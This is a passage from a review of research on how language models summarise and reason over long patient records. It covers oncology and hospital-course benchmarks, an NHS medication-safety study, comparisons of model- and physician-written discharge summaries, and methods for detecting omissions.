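The model reads only what was in the record at the time of the decision. For the staging decision, for example, it has the biopsy result and scans but not the stage the doctors later recorded, so it can't copy the answer.

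Three radiation oncologists wrote templates for what a good reply must contain in each phase. A language model helped fill in each patient's facts, and the oncologists reviewed the results. This produced 17,688 patient-specific criteria, about 19 per decision point. The criteria cover the decision, the use of evidence from the record, the assessment of the patient's current status, unsupported claims, and safety. An automated judge, GPT-OSS-120B (2025), graded the replies of 30 models one criterion at a time.

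### Omissions and errors by phase

One patient's notes mention cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. To meet one criterion at the treatment decision, the reply must recognise that cirrhosis makes chemotherapy riskier. Not mentioning this counts as an omission, while saying that the patient's liver is no obstacle to chemotherapy counts as an error because it contradicts the evidence. A reply earns one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it where the criterion allows, and nothing for an omission, and it loses half a point for an error.

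"Omission" has a wider meaning here than it does for summaries. It includes a test that the model should have recommended, even though the record never mentions that test.

The table shows how often each kind of failure occurred, as a percentage of the criteria, across all 30 models.

| Phase | Decision omitted | Decision wrong | Evidence omitted | Evidence wrong | Status omitted | Status wrong |
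|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-up | 33.4 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 17.9 | 0.6 |
| Diagnosis | 11.3 | 15.4 | 3.7 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| Staging | 3.1 | 48.2 | 13.0 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 37.8 |
| Treatment | 19.3 | 3.2 | 25.7 | 3.8 | 29.0 | 3.6 |
| Toxicity | 16.6 | 7.1 | 15.5 | 5.9 | 26.2 | 8.2 |
| Follow-up | 30.4 | 1.0 | 31.8 | 4.9 | 14.0 | 10.2 |

In work-up, models usually suggested a biopsy and scans but often left out hepatitis B screening, organ-function tests, or the hearing and dental checks that patients need before treatment starts. A reviewer who checked only whether the suggested tests were sensible would miss these omissions. In staging, models nearly always gave an answer, but it was often wrong. They misidentified the structures the tumour had invaded, counted unremarkable lymph nodes as cancerous, or misapplied the rules for combining the findings into an overall stage.

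Part of this contrast comes from the format of the questions. A work-up reply is a list marked against about seven expected items per patient, and a model that fails an item such as "recommend hepatitis B screening" has usually omitted it rather than contradicted it. A staging question requires a specific category, so a model that doesn't know the answer will usually guess and be wrong. The two rates are therefore not evidence that models are more careless in one phase and more ignorant in the other.

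The staging figure may understate the difficulty. The 130 patients had 520 decision criteria, or four each, which would fit one each for the tumour (T), the lymph nodes (N), distant spread (M) and the overall stage. None of these patients had distant spread, so the M category was probably easy. If the models always got it right, their error rate on the other three was about 64%.

Some of these errors may come from outdated knowledge of the staging rules rather than from misreading the records. The researchers told the models to use the ninth edition of the rules, which dates from 2024, but did not include the rules in the prompt. Much of what the models learned about staging in training probably follows older editions.

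Stronger models omitted far fewer of the expected decisions. GPT-5.1 (2025) omitted 1.9% in work-up and about 8% in follow-up. The high omission rates in the table are thus due in large part to small models such as HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (2024), which omitted 42.5% of everything expected of it. Stronger models had a much smaller advantage in staging, where GPT-5.1 got 29.4% of decisions wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), the best of the 30 models on this measure, got 27.9% wrong. None of the 30 is a leading laboratory's newest model.

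The rates also aren't estimates of how often such failures would occur in a clinic, because Zhang and colleagues deliberately added patients in less common situations.

### Why good use of evidence did not ensure a good decision

Scoring evidence and decisions separately gives some idea of where a model went wrong. In work-up, HealthGPT-Pro-4B (2026) scored 93 out of 100 for its use of evidence but 37 for its decisions, while GPT-5.1 scored 94 and 97. Both reported the patient's symptoms and earlier findings correctly, but HealthGPT-Pro-4B then failed to recommend most of the tests that should follow, which shows a lack of medical judgement or knowledge rather than a reading error.

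The same gap can appear within one model. GPT-5.1 scored 96 for evidence and 95 for decisions in diagnosis, but 90 and 54 in staging. A pathology report often states the diagnosis, so a model that finds the report has little left to do. For staging, it has to turn a radiologist's description into a category. For the patient with cirrhosis, a scan showed that the tumour had grown into the fat beside the throat, but showed no clear damage to the base of the skull. The model has to classify this as T2 and find that nothing in the scan supports T3 or T4.

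Models that cited more evidence did not always make better decisions. For treatment, Baichuan-M2-32B (2025) scored 91 for evidence and 69 for decisions, while GPT-5.1 scored 83 and 94. An evidence criterion tests whether the reply mentions a fact, but a model may use a fact without mentioning it.

The follow-up results are hard to interpret. The models omitted 31.8% of the expected evidence, and GPT-5.1 still omitted about 20%. The missing facts include when treatment ended and what the latest scans found. A model has to pick these out of a long history, so the models plausibly overlooked them. But the question asked for a follow-up plan supported by the "key evidence", so a model could reasonably have kept its account of the past short.

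GPT-5.1's decision scores from work-up to follow-up were 97, 95, 54, 94, 79 and 82. Record length doesn't explain this overall pattern, because scores should fall steadily as the history grows if length is the main cause of bad decisions. The lowest score came before treatment began, and the score recovered at the next decision. Longer histories could explain the lower scores in the last two phases, but the tasks also change.

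### Broad questions and checklists

The results so far come from questions that named the task, such as determining the patient's clinical stage. Each model also answered two other versions of these questions. The broad version was the same in every phase and asked the model to assess the patient's situation and state what to do next. The checklist version listed the parts of a full answer, which for staging were the three categories with the evidence for each, the overall stage and the staging system. The records and criteria were the same for all three versions.

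Decision scores fell for all 30 models when they were asked the broad question, by a median of 10.5 points. In work-up, 88% of replies scored lower, while in diagnosis 85% kept the same score. In one work-up case, a model recommended a biopsy, a search for distant spread and routine blood tests when asked which tests the patient needed, but left out all three when asked the broad question. Both questions came with the same record, so neither a lack of medical knowledge nor an unreadable history can explain this omission.

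A broad question doesn't require a complete list, though, and Zhang and colleagues accept that a lower score here need not mean a wrong answer. The result still matters, because a busy doctor may well type "what next?" and assume the reply is complete.

Checklists raised the average decision score for 28 models, but the median gain was only 2.2 points. In follow-up, more replies got worse (43%) than better (38%). The score for avoiding unsupported claims fell for 28 models, and the safety score fell for 19.

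In one toxicity case, the reply produced with the checklist added a grade for the patient's mucositis, an inflammation of the mouth and throat lining. But it also presented an unconfirmed inflammation of the oesophagus as fact, and it recommended interrupting radiotherapy without establishing whether the treatment was still under way. Because a checklist calls for an entry under every heading, it may lead a model to supply an answer when the record has none.

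### How well the automated judge agreed with doctors

Three physicians marked 108 replies from 12 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts. On average they gave the same mark as the judge on 80.1% of criteria and the same mark as each other on 84.0%, so the judge looks almost as reliable as another doctor. But agreement with the judge varied widely by phase, from 96% in diagnosis to about 83% in work-up, staging and treatment, 75% in follow-up and 63% in toxicity. The contrast between omissions in work-up and errors in staging is large enough to hold despite this disagreement, but the toxicity figures are less reliable.

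Unsupported claims are a bigger problem, because the judge agreed with the physicians on only 84.8% of these criteria, while the physicians agreed with each other on 99.0%. The average scores imply that the judge marked roughly 5 to 27% of these criteria as failed, depending on the model, and its own mistakes could account for a good part of those failures. An automated judge also raised many false alarms in the study of psychiatric discharge summaries described earlier. Checklists may cause more unsupported claims, or they may just produce longer replies that give the judge more to misread.

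For the median model, 50.6% of follow-up replies failed at least one criterion on unsupported claims, compared with 7.5% of diagnosis replies. But each follow-up reply had to meet seven such criteria, and each diagnosis reply about two. If failures are independent, the failure rates per criterion are roughly 10% and 4%, so follow-up is still worse, but by a factor of two to three instead of nearly seven.

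### Treatment changes during a hospital stay

NPC-RubricBench treats each decision separately, so it doesn't test whether a model revises a plan that isn't working. *ClinicalMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by following whole episodes of care. It divides each episode into "courses", in which the patient has new complaints and the doctor examines, assesses and treats the patient again. The 5,804 English cases come from published case reports and average 5.1 courses. The 1,275 Chinese cases come from hospital records and average 3.4.

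The tasks follow the patient through four stages:

1. The model chooses a hospital department from the patient's main complaint.
2. In the first course, it recommends tests, makes a preliminary diagnosis and plans treatment.
3. In each later course, it reads what came before, then recommends tests, reassesses the patient and updates the treatment.
4. At discharge, it gives a final diagnosis based on the whole history.

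In the simulated version, GPT-4o-mini (2024) plays the patient and an examiner, who gives a test result only if the model being evaluated has ordered that test. A simpler version gives the model each task in a single turn.

The table gives some results for the English cases, in percent. The score for tests is the share of tests in the record that the model also recommended. The score for treatment measures the overlap between the model's plan and the one in the record.

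| Model | Tests, first course | Tests, later courses | Treatment, first course | Treatment, later courses | Preliminary diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 28.2 | 25.8 | 13.2 | 4.7 | 31.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 17.7 | 17.2 | 11.6 | 2.3 | 34.7 | 93.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning (2025) | 14.0 | 13.0 | 12.9 | 5.9 | 28.1 | 70.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 17.3 | 15.6 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 20.5 | 82.2 |
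| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B (2024) | 59.0 | 58.4 | 8.2 | 1.6 | 20.0 | 76.1 |

Treatment scores fell by about half or more after the first course. Models may have failed to notice how the patient had changed, but later treatment may also be harder to choose, or the record may contain only a short entry, such as a change of dose, that is difficult to match. The scores don't show which of these explains the drop. Telling the model exactly what had changed since the last course would help, because any remaining failures would lie in the choice of treatment.

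Strict marking must explain part of the low treatment scores, since two good doctors can treat the same patient differently, but it can't explain all of it. Hou and colleagues report that humans averaged 87.5% across 11 measures on the English cases. Even if they scored perfectly on the other nine measures, they must have averaged at least 31% on the two treatment measures.

In diagnosis, by contrast, every model in the table did much better at discharge than at admission, so more history evidently doesn't always hurt. The input for the final diagnosis includes the assessments from every earlier course, so the model may mostly need to find an answer that is already written there.

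The ranking of models is less informative. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B's overall average was slightly higher than GPT-5-mini's (47.8% against 46.9%), largely because it named more of the tests the patients had. This measure doesn't penalise unnecessary tests, so a model that orders everything scores well. GPT-4o-mini also beat the newer GPT-5-mini by 35 points on the final diagnosis, which is odd. The diagnosis score may depend heavily on how many diagnoses a model lists or how it words them.

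The benchmark is limited in what it can show about worsening illness because the researchers removed patients who died and, among the English cases, also those who did not improve. Senior clinicians then checked 4,000 cases on six points, such as whether the treatment was appropriate, and reportedly passed 93.3% of them. That figure can't be quite right, because a case had to pass on every point and only 91.9% passed on one of them. Most of the cases are probably still sound.

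### Medication reviews on real NHS records

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-OSS-120B on the records of real patients in north-west England. The model, which also served as the judge in NPC-RubricBench, read each patient's history in date order, listed the problems with their medication and proposed what to do.

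The 277 patients' cases ranged from simple to complex. The researchers selected 100 people with a known prescribing risk, 100 similar people without one, and another 100 from the wider group without one. They then excluded 23 whose data were poor. One clinician with expertise in medication safety reviewed the model's output for every patient.

The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 patients, and the model flagged all of them. It also flagged 12 of the 71 patients in whom the clinician found no such problem. But it identified all the problems correctly in only 121 patients, and proposed a fully correct action for 71 of those. Its output was entirely correct for these 71 and for the 59 patients it rightly did not flag, or 130 of 277 (47%). In 28 patients, everything the model flagged was right, but it missed another problem.

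Normand and colleagues counted 178 failures. Only 25 were factual. For example, the model gave the wrong contents for Monomil XL, a heart drug, in three different patients. They class the other 153 as failures of contextual reasoning:

- acting too confidently on uncertain information (51)
- applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient (49)
- misunderstanding how British healthcare works (30)
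- choosing the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it (23)

The ratio of about six to one is their main evidence that models have more trouble applying medical knowledge than possessing it.

### Misread histories, poor judgement and missing facts

"Contextual reasoning" covers very different kinds of failure, as some of the published cases illustrate.

| What was in the record | What the model advised | What went wrong |
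|---|---|---|
| One prescription for venlafaxine, an antidepressant, had replaced another | Stop both, because they add up to 525 mg a day | Misread history |
| A note to stop simvastatin during a course of antibiotics | Stop simvastatin immediately | Misread history |
| Ramipril, prescribed only until the similar drug quinapril was back in stock | Treat the two as a dangerous duplication | Misread history |
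| A frail 80-year-old had come off four kinds of heart medicine nine months earlier | Restart all of them | Poor judgement |
| A 76-year-old with memory problems was taking amitriptyline, which can make them worse | Stop it at once, without tapering | Poor judgement |
| Type 1 diabetes, but no insulin prescription | Start insulin urgently | Fact missing from the record |

In the first three cases the answer was in the record. The venlafaxine mistake is a temporal error, since both doses were real but belonged to different periods. The frail patient's case is different because the model identified that the drugs had stopped, but did not account for the fact that stopping them was probably right for someone near the end of life. The patient with diabetes must have been getting insulin, most likely from a hospital, but the GP record didn't include it. The model should have asked about this before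 recommending anything.

Normand and colleagues put the three cases above under misunderstandings of British healthcare and don't count misread histories separately. The same group includes a patient who took perindopril, a blood pressure drug, as a 2 mg and a 4 mg tablet. The model recommended a single 6 mg tablet, which doesn't exist. That error reflects a gap in knowledge, which is how the paper describes the whole group. Counting all 30 cases in the group as factual errors would lower the ratio from six to one to about two to one.

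The model made the mistakes in this group even though it had been told that duplicate prescriptions are often deliberate and that it should check whether an issue was current or already resolved. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain these mistakes either, and a general reminder was not enough to prevent them.

Other instructions probably encouraged overconfidence. The model had to propose a specific action, could not just refer the patient to a specialist, and had no way to ask for more information. For one drug combination, the prompt gave "Stop verapamil immediately" as the start of a sample answer. The only failure a clinician rated as potentially severe was advice to stop verapamil at once, for a patient who was probably taking it to control a fast heart rate. The 51 cases of overconfidence are therefore weak evidence of how the model would behave if it could ask a question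 first.

The data also made some failures likely, because the records contained codes and short prescription notes but not the doctors' free-text notes. If a model misjudges a prescription whose purpose isn't given in these records, the cause could be the missing note or the model's reasoning.

Giving a model the relevant facts and repeating the question would show whether its error came from misreading the record or from poor judgement. ObGynLongBench did this with selected evidence, but NPC-RubricBench and the NHS study did not.

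The NHS study offers a little evidence on complexity. Based on the clinician's marks, the model scored 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1 for patients on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. But age, number of drugs and number of long-term conditions together explained only 10% of the variation in scores. Normand and colleagues did not analyse record length itself.

If someone had followed the advice without checking it, 48% of the failures would have caused no harm, 44% would have caused mild harm, and 7.5% would have caused lasting harm or harm that needed further treatment.

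### The effect of showing the clinician the model's answer

The clinician in the NHS study reviewed each patient with the model's output on the screen. This can cause automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The clinician and the model agreed on whether action was needed for 95.7% of patients. From ten repeated runs per patient, Normand and colleagues estimated that a fresh run would match the clinician's verdict only 87.8% of the time. The gap suggests that the clinician was partly following whichever answer the model had given.

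The perfect detection rate therefore doesn't show that the model caught every problem. If the model missed a problem and the clinician reading its output overlooked it too, the study counted the patient as correctly cleared. This design is more likely to hide omissions than other kinds of error.

To compare models, the researchers used an automated scorer built from the same clinician's verdicts, so it inherits any such bias. They showed that it gave nearly the same marks when it rescored the same output, but this doesn't show that the marks were accurate. It gave GPT-OSS-120B 0.46 out of 1 and MedGemma 27B (2025) 0.24, a large enough difference to believe even from a rough scorer.

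The model's advice also varied between repeated runs on the same record. When it first found nothing that needed action, it raised a problem in another run 37% of the time.

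## Clinicians' reviews of generated summaries

Two good doctors would write different summaries of the same notes, so no single summary can serve as the correct answer. Researchers therefore ask clinicians to read each summary alongside the record and mark what is wrong or missing. Clinicians can notice omissions that a fixed set of questions would miss. However, the number of errors and omissions they count depends a good deal on how they search and what they compare the summary with.

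### Errors in summaries of a single visit

The simplest case is summarising one note from one visit. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had two models summarise the doctor's note from each of 100 randomly selected emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The median note had about 800 words. Two resident doctors checked every summary for errors, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The table gives the percentage of summaries with each kind of error.

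| | GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one omission | 50 | 47 |
| At least one hallucination | 64 | 42 |
| At least one inaccuracy | 36 | 10 |
| No errors | 10 | 33 |

The notes were short, so a long record can't explain the omissions. GPT-4 most often left out examination findings, such as a heart murmur, and one summary omitted a possible Tylenol overdose. GPT-4's summaries contained far fewer inaccuracies than the older model's but almost as many omissions, perhaps because they were about a third shorter.

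The hallucination figure probably overstates how often hallucinations would occur in a working hospital, where the tool would have the complete notes. UCSF had removed identifying details from the notes, and 15 of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations were attempts to fill the gaps this left.

A senior emergency physician scored each of GPT-4's errors for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57, below the score for distress or inconvenience. Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42. But three errors scored 4 or more, meaning possible permanent harm. In the worst, GPT-4 filled a gap by attributing a patient's vertigo to a probable stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. The other two were omissions. One summary didn't mention that staff had raised the hospital's stroke alarm, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

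### Old findings presented as new

A model can get the order of events wrong even within a single visit. In two of its ten inaccuracies, GPT-4 presented an interim plan as the final one. One of these summaries included an instruction to follow up laboratory tests and psychiatric advice. That had been the plan at a shift handover, but the doctors had since decided that the patient was safe to go home.

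The risk grows when the model also reads about earlier visits. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, had GPT-4o (2024) write "one-liners", the single sentences emergency doctors use to introduce a patient's current complaint and relevant history. The model could draw on up to seven notes, one of each type, averaging 5,598 words in total. The notes all came from the patient's most recent hospital stay, although the paper describes the task as synthesis across several admissions. Older illnesses would therefore have appeared only where the note writers had mentioned them.

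In early trials, the researchers repeatedly saw two kinds of temporal error. In the first, which they call "timeline collapse", the model presents a chronic condition as a new complaint. For the invented patient with the kidney injury, a visit 6 summary might describe her creatinine of 1.3 as a new problem, although it has been at that level since visit 5. Her doctor might then order tests she doesn't need.

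The second is "result misattribution", in which the model assigns an old test result to the current visit. If a summary at visit 3 gave her creatinine as 1.0, which was the result from visit 2, it would hide the kidney injury when the doctor needed to know about it.

Golchini and colleagues then included worked examples in the prompt. For each patient, the software found three similar cases and added the one-liner a physician had written for each. The researchers report that the examples "substantially reduced" both errors without eliminating them, but they give no counts from before or after, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The examples may have helped by showing where the history ends and today's complaint begins.

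Physicians make this kind of mistake too. For one patient, a reviewer noticed that the model's one-liner and the physician's both mentioned a blood clot in a vein of the brain. Doctors had suspected a clot at first, but the final scan apparently didn't show one.

### Models and doctors on the same patients

An omission rate of 47% is hard to judge without knowing how often doctors omit things from their own summaries, and Williams and colleagues had no doctor-written summaries for comparison. The comparison matters because a hospital that turns down a tool will keep relying on its doctors' summaries, or have no summary when they don't have time to write one.

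*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) makes that comparison for 100 UCSF hospital stays of three to six days. GPT-4 Turbo (2023) read all the notes from a stay, up to 31,000 tokens, and wrote the narrative part of the discharge summary. Twenty-two physicians reviewed the summaries without being told which one a doctor had written. Two hospital physicians checked each summary against the notes for errors, and the researchers merged their lists.

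| Average per summary | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The model made about one more error per summary than the physicians, and omissions account for four fifths of the difference. The small difference in hallucinations could be due to chance. Reviewers still rated both kinds of summary about equally good, presumably because they liked the model's shorter and more coherent text. An overall rating is therefore a poor guide to safety, since a shorter summary can be more pleasant to read but also leave out information.

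A typical error by the model was no more harmful than one by a physician. The model's summaries as a whole scored higher for harm, perhaps because their errors added up, but their average score was still below the level of inconvenience. Eleven errors, six by the model and five by physicians, scored 4 or more for harm, and ten of them were omissions.

A study at a Dutch hospital found a similar trade-off between completeness and brevity with a newer model, GPT-4o, used inside the hospital's record system. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments. Reviewers who didn't know whether a physician or the model had written each summary found the model's less complete, equally correct and more concise, and the total scores were the same.

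Mehri and colleagues also asked the two reviewers of each summary whether they would trust it in routine care. At least one reviewer said no to 43 of the model's summaries, compared with 13 of the physicians'. The total scores were equal despite this difference because a point for concision counted as much as a point for completeness. Some of the missing facts may never have reached the model, since it received test results and scan findings only if somebody had written them into a note.

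In the study of simulated general practice records, by contrast, reviewers thought the model's summaries were less likely than the doctors' to leave out something important. Shemtob and colleagues had seven general practitioners (GPs) write 70 records, each with ten consultations spread over at least two years. GPT-4 and a GP who had not written the record each summarised it in about 100 words. Three other GPs rated both summaries and gave the GPs' a slightly higher overall score (7.39 out of 10, against 7.00 for the model's).

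The results may differ from those of the hospital studies because of how selective each writer was. Raters agreed 92% of the time that the GPs' summaries contained no superfluous information, but only 40% of the time for the model's. The model seems to have missed less because it included more. In the UCSF and Dutch studies, the model-written summaries were more concise and missed more. Ten consultations also give a writer much less to choose from than all the notes of a hospital stay.

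These ratings may favour the GPs somewhat. The raters correctly identified the author about 90% of the time, so the blinding largely failed, and they were judging their own colleagues. All seven were also co-authors of the paper.

### Why a doctor's summary is an imperfect standard

The physicians' one-liners in the emergency study came from live visits, where the doctor had talked to and examined the patient. The reviewers saw only the earlier notes, the patient's age and sex, and the complaint. If a one-liner included a new illness that the patient had mentioned at the bedside, the illness would have looked made up to the reviewers.

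This probably explains part of the model's high marks in that study. The 21 emergency physicians rated its one-liners 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.40 for those written by physicians, and preferred them for completeness and usefulness. One reviewer chose the model's version because it had no "invented" medical history. Golchini and colleagues removed the 12 cases, out of 111, in which the physician's one-liner gave a different complaint from the one the model received, but accept that some of the bias remains and that the model's true advantage is probably smaller.

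The reviewers' direct choices were much closer. They preferred the model's summary in 50 of the 99 remaining cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties. Chance could explain that difference. Only one person reviewed each case, so nobody knows how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

The same gap in the notes could explain some of the hallucinations that reviewers found in physicians' discharge summaries, because a doctor may correctly record something she learned on the ward that isn't in any earlier note.

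Clinicians also leave facts out of their notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations they described. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, with an average of 10.7 such differences per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common difference in the first collection. The standard was strict, since a good note can leave out much of what a patient says. Even so, a researcher who treats such notes as the correct record will mark a model down for including facts that the clinician left out by mistake, and won't notice when both omit the same fact.

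The GPs in the simulated study spent longer reading each record than they usually could before an appointment, so their summaries may have been better than those a GP could write in a normal clinic.

### Why omissions are hard to count

To find hallucinations, a reviewer can check each sentence of the summary for support in the record, and software can do much of this checking. This method can't find omissions, because a missing fact has no sentence in the summary to check. To find those, the reviewer has to start from the record, decide which facts matter, and look for each one in the summary. When the record has hundreds of notes, this takes far more work than the summary was meant to save.

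To test automated judges, Fox and colleagues made copies of consultation notes, each with a single flaw, either a missing fact or a statement they had added or altered. Language models set up as judges in eight different ways then scored each original and its copy. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judges recognised the worse note at 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered statement, but only at 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the instructions or combining several votes did not make the judges usable.

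It helped to have a model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each in the note. With this approach, the better of two methods detected 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of sound notes. The lead author works for Composo, a company in the field, though the results are not favorable to the technology. Human reviewers may not have the same trouble with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

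It's also not always clear whether a fact is missing. Notes repeat information, and when the researchers tried to remove a fact completely, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. For the patient with six creatinine results, a summary might read "earlier kidney injury, creatinine now 1.3" without mentioning ibuprofen. Reviewers could disagree about whether leaving out the cause of the injury counts as an omission.

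The second reviewer's objection would be strong if the next doctor were about to prescribe a painkiller, but weak if the doctor were examining a mole. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a summary tool that used one fixed prompt for all users. Emergency physicians and primary care physicians look for different things in a record, so a single summary can be complete for one group and not for the other. One reviewer in that study objected that a summary didn't mention that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant. Another complained that a summary for a colonoscopy listed bunions and chicken pox.

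Ratings of importance also differ between models. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of various details, the grades agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.66 with a written set of rules and a different pair of models. An omission count therefore depends on the rules for what matters, and counts from studies with different rules can't be compared directly.

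### How OmitEHR looks for omissions

One way to decide what matters is to ask a language model. *CARE* (2026) takes this approach, scoring every sentence of the record for importance and for whether the summary covers it. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, instead learn importance from what clinicians chose to include in past summaries. Their system deals with the "brief hospital course", the part of a discharge summary that tells the story of the stay. It works in five steps:

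1. The researchers collected 5,000 hospital stays and split the notes into 2.9 million sentences, about 580 per stay. They left out the discharge summaries and removed templated text.
2. GPT-5-mini (2025) compared each sentence with the hospital course that a clinician had written. It labelled 5.9% of the sentences as directly included, 30.5% as indirectly related and 63.5% as not related.
3. A much smaller model learned to predict from a sentence and its surroundings whether a clinician would have used it. The researchers call this probability the sentence's salience.
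4. For a new patient, the small model ranks all the sentences by salience and keeps the top 100, dropping exact repeats.
5. A large language model checks whether the generated summary covers each of the 100. Those it doesn't cover are candidate omissions.

The large model processes only 100 candidates for any record, so this part of the cost does not grow with the record's length. Checking one summary took under 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13.

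To test the system, Lin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) write the hospital course for 25 stays. Two clinicians separately judged whether each of the ten highest-ranked candidates for each stay was a meaningful omission. They did the same for a full model pipeline, in which GPT-5-mini scored the importance of every sentence.

| | OmitEHR | Full model pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
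| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 | 83 |
| The same, per summary | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 | 17 |
| The same, per summary | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Stays with an omission that both confirmed | 24 | 12 |

OmitEHR found more confirmed omissions by either count, and its lead was larger by the stricter one. But the clinicians often disagreed. Only one clinician supported 70 of OmitEHR's 141 confirmed omissions, and kappa was 0.43 for its candidates and 0.18 for the other pipeline's. Clinicians usually rejected a candidate because they considered the fact unimportant, so even two specialists with the whole record disagreed about what a summary needs.

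The figure of 5.6 may understate the number of omissions in a typical summary, because the clinicians saw only ten candidates per stay and never searched the record for others. The system also considered only the 100 top-ranked sentences, which, by GPT-5-mini's labels, included only about half of those reflected in the clinicians' own summaries.

But the figure could also be too high. The software removed identical sentences but not different wordings of the same fact, so two confirmed candidates may describe the same omission. Each candidate came with a short explanation by a language model, which may have made the candidate seem more important. The researchers didn't mix in any sentences that the summary already covered, so they can't estimate how often the clinicians would have confirmed a false candidate.

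The UCSF reviewers found fewer omissions per summary (1.75) than OmitEHR's reviewers did, even though the UCSF study used an older model. The difference more likely comes from how the reviewers searched than from models getting worse. The UCSF physicians had to notice omissions unaided, whereas OmitEHR's reviewers judged sentences that software showed them. Reviewers without such help probably miss many omissions, so the rates in the other studies may be too low.

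Learning from past summaries also has a drawback. If a hospital's doctors rarely wrote down why they stopped a drug, the system will learn to rank such reasons low and won't report when they are missing. Lin and colleagues tested the method on single internal medicine stays at one hospital, so it's unclear how well it would work on ten years of outpatient notes, which may have no clinician-written summaries to learn from.

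### How serious the omissions are

Counting errors gives a missing bunion the same weight as a missing stroke warning. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, instead graded each error by its consequences. The model wrote its notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, not patient records, so it never had to search a long history. They ran 18 experiments on GPT-4 (2023), each with 25 consultations, and most of the experiments varied the prompt or procedure.

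Two doctors reviewed every note, and a senior clinician resolved their disagreements. An error was "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The researchers then rated the risk of major errors by combining how often they occurred with how severe the harm could be, from minor injury or inconvenience to several deaths.

| | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
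| Sentences affected | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) |
| Major errors | 286 (16.7%) | 84 (44%) |
| Errors per note | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Major errors per note | 0.64 | 0.19 |

The two percentages in the first row have different denominators. The hallucination rate is a percentage of the sentences in the notes. The omission rate is the percentage of transcript sentences that should have been reflected in the note but were not, and a transcript is nearly four times as long as a note and contains a lot of small talk. Omissions were nine times as common as hallucinations per note, a much larger difference than the one between the percentages.

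In Asgari and colleagues' study, the notes had over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, if each sentence counts as one error. The real ratio may be smaller, since people often spread one fact over several sentences when they talk. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm, because a larger share of them were major. That is true of any single error, but omissions were far more common. More than half of the major omissions concerned the problem that had brought the patient in, and about a third concerned the patient's history, including medication and allergies.

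In one of the experiments, clinicians' notes had fewer omissions than the model's but slightly more hallucinations, much as in the UCSF study.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected the number of errors. One revision, which among other things told the model to include important negative findings and to list every drug with its dose, cut major omissions over 25 notes from 24 to 10. In another series of experiments, repeated revisions cut them from 61 to none. However, having the model extract a list of facts before it wrote the note raised major omissions from the structured prompt's 24 to 47, and major hallucinations from 4 to 25. A list of facts can therefore make a new note worse even though it can help a model check a finished one, perhaps because the model writes the new note using only the facts on the list.

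All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which was developing such a product. They also appear to have revised the prompts using the same consultations they used to measure the improvement, so the best prompts would probably do somewhat worse on new consultations.

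## Error rates in tools that hospitals already use

In nearly all the studies described so far, researchers chose the records and set the task. When clinicians use a tool in a hospital, they choose the patients and ask their own questions, and nobody has prepared the correct answers. A few groups have tried to estimate error rates under these conditions, either by having software check the summaries or by asking the doctors who use them.

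### How widely hospitals use these tools

An estimated 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, the kind that writes text, in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier, according to a survey of 2,203 hospitals in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The most common use was turning conversations with patients into notes (73%), which needn't involve reading a long record. Fewer hospitals used it for tasks that usually do require reading one: discharge summaries (34%), nurses' end-of-shift handover summaries (33%), and summaries of patients moving to another place of care (26%).

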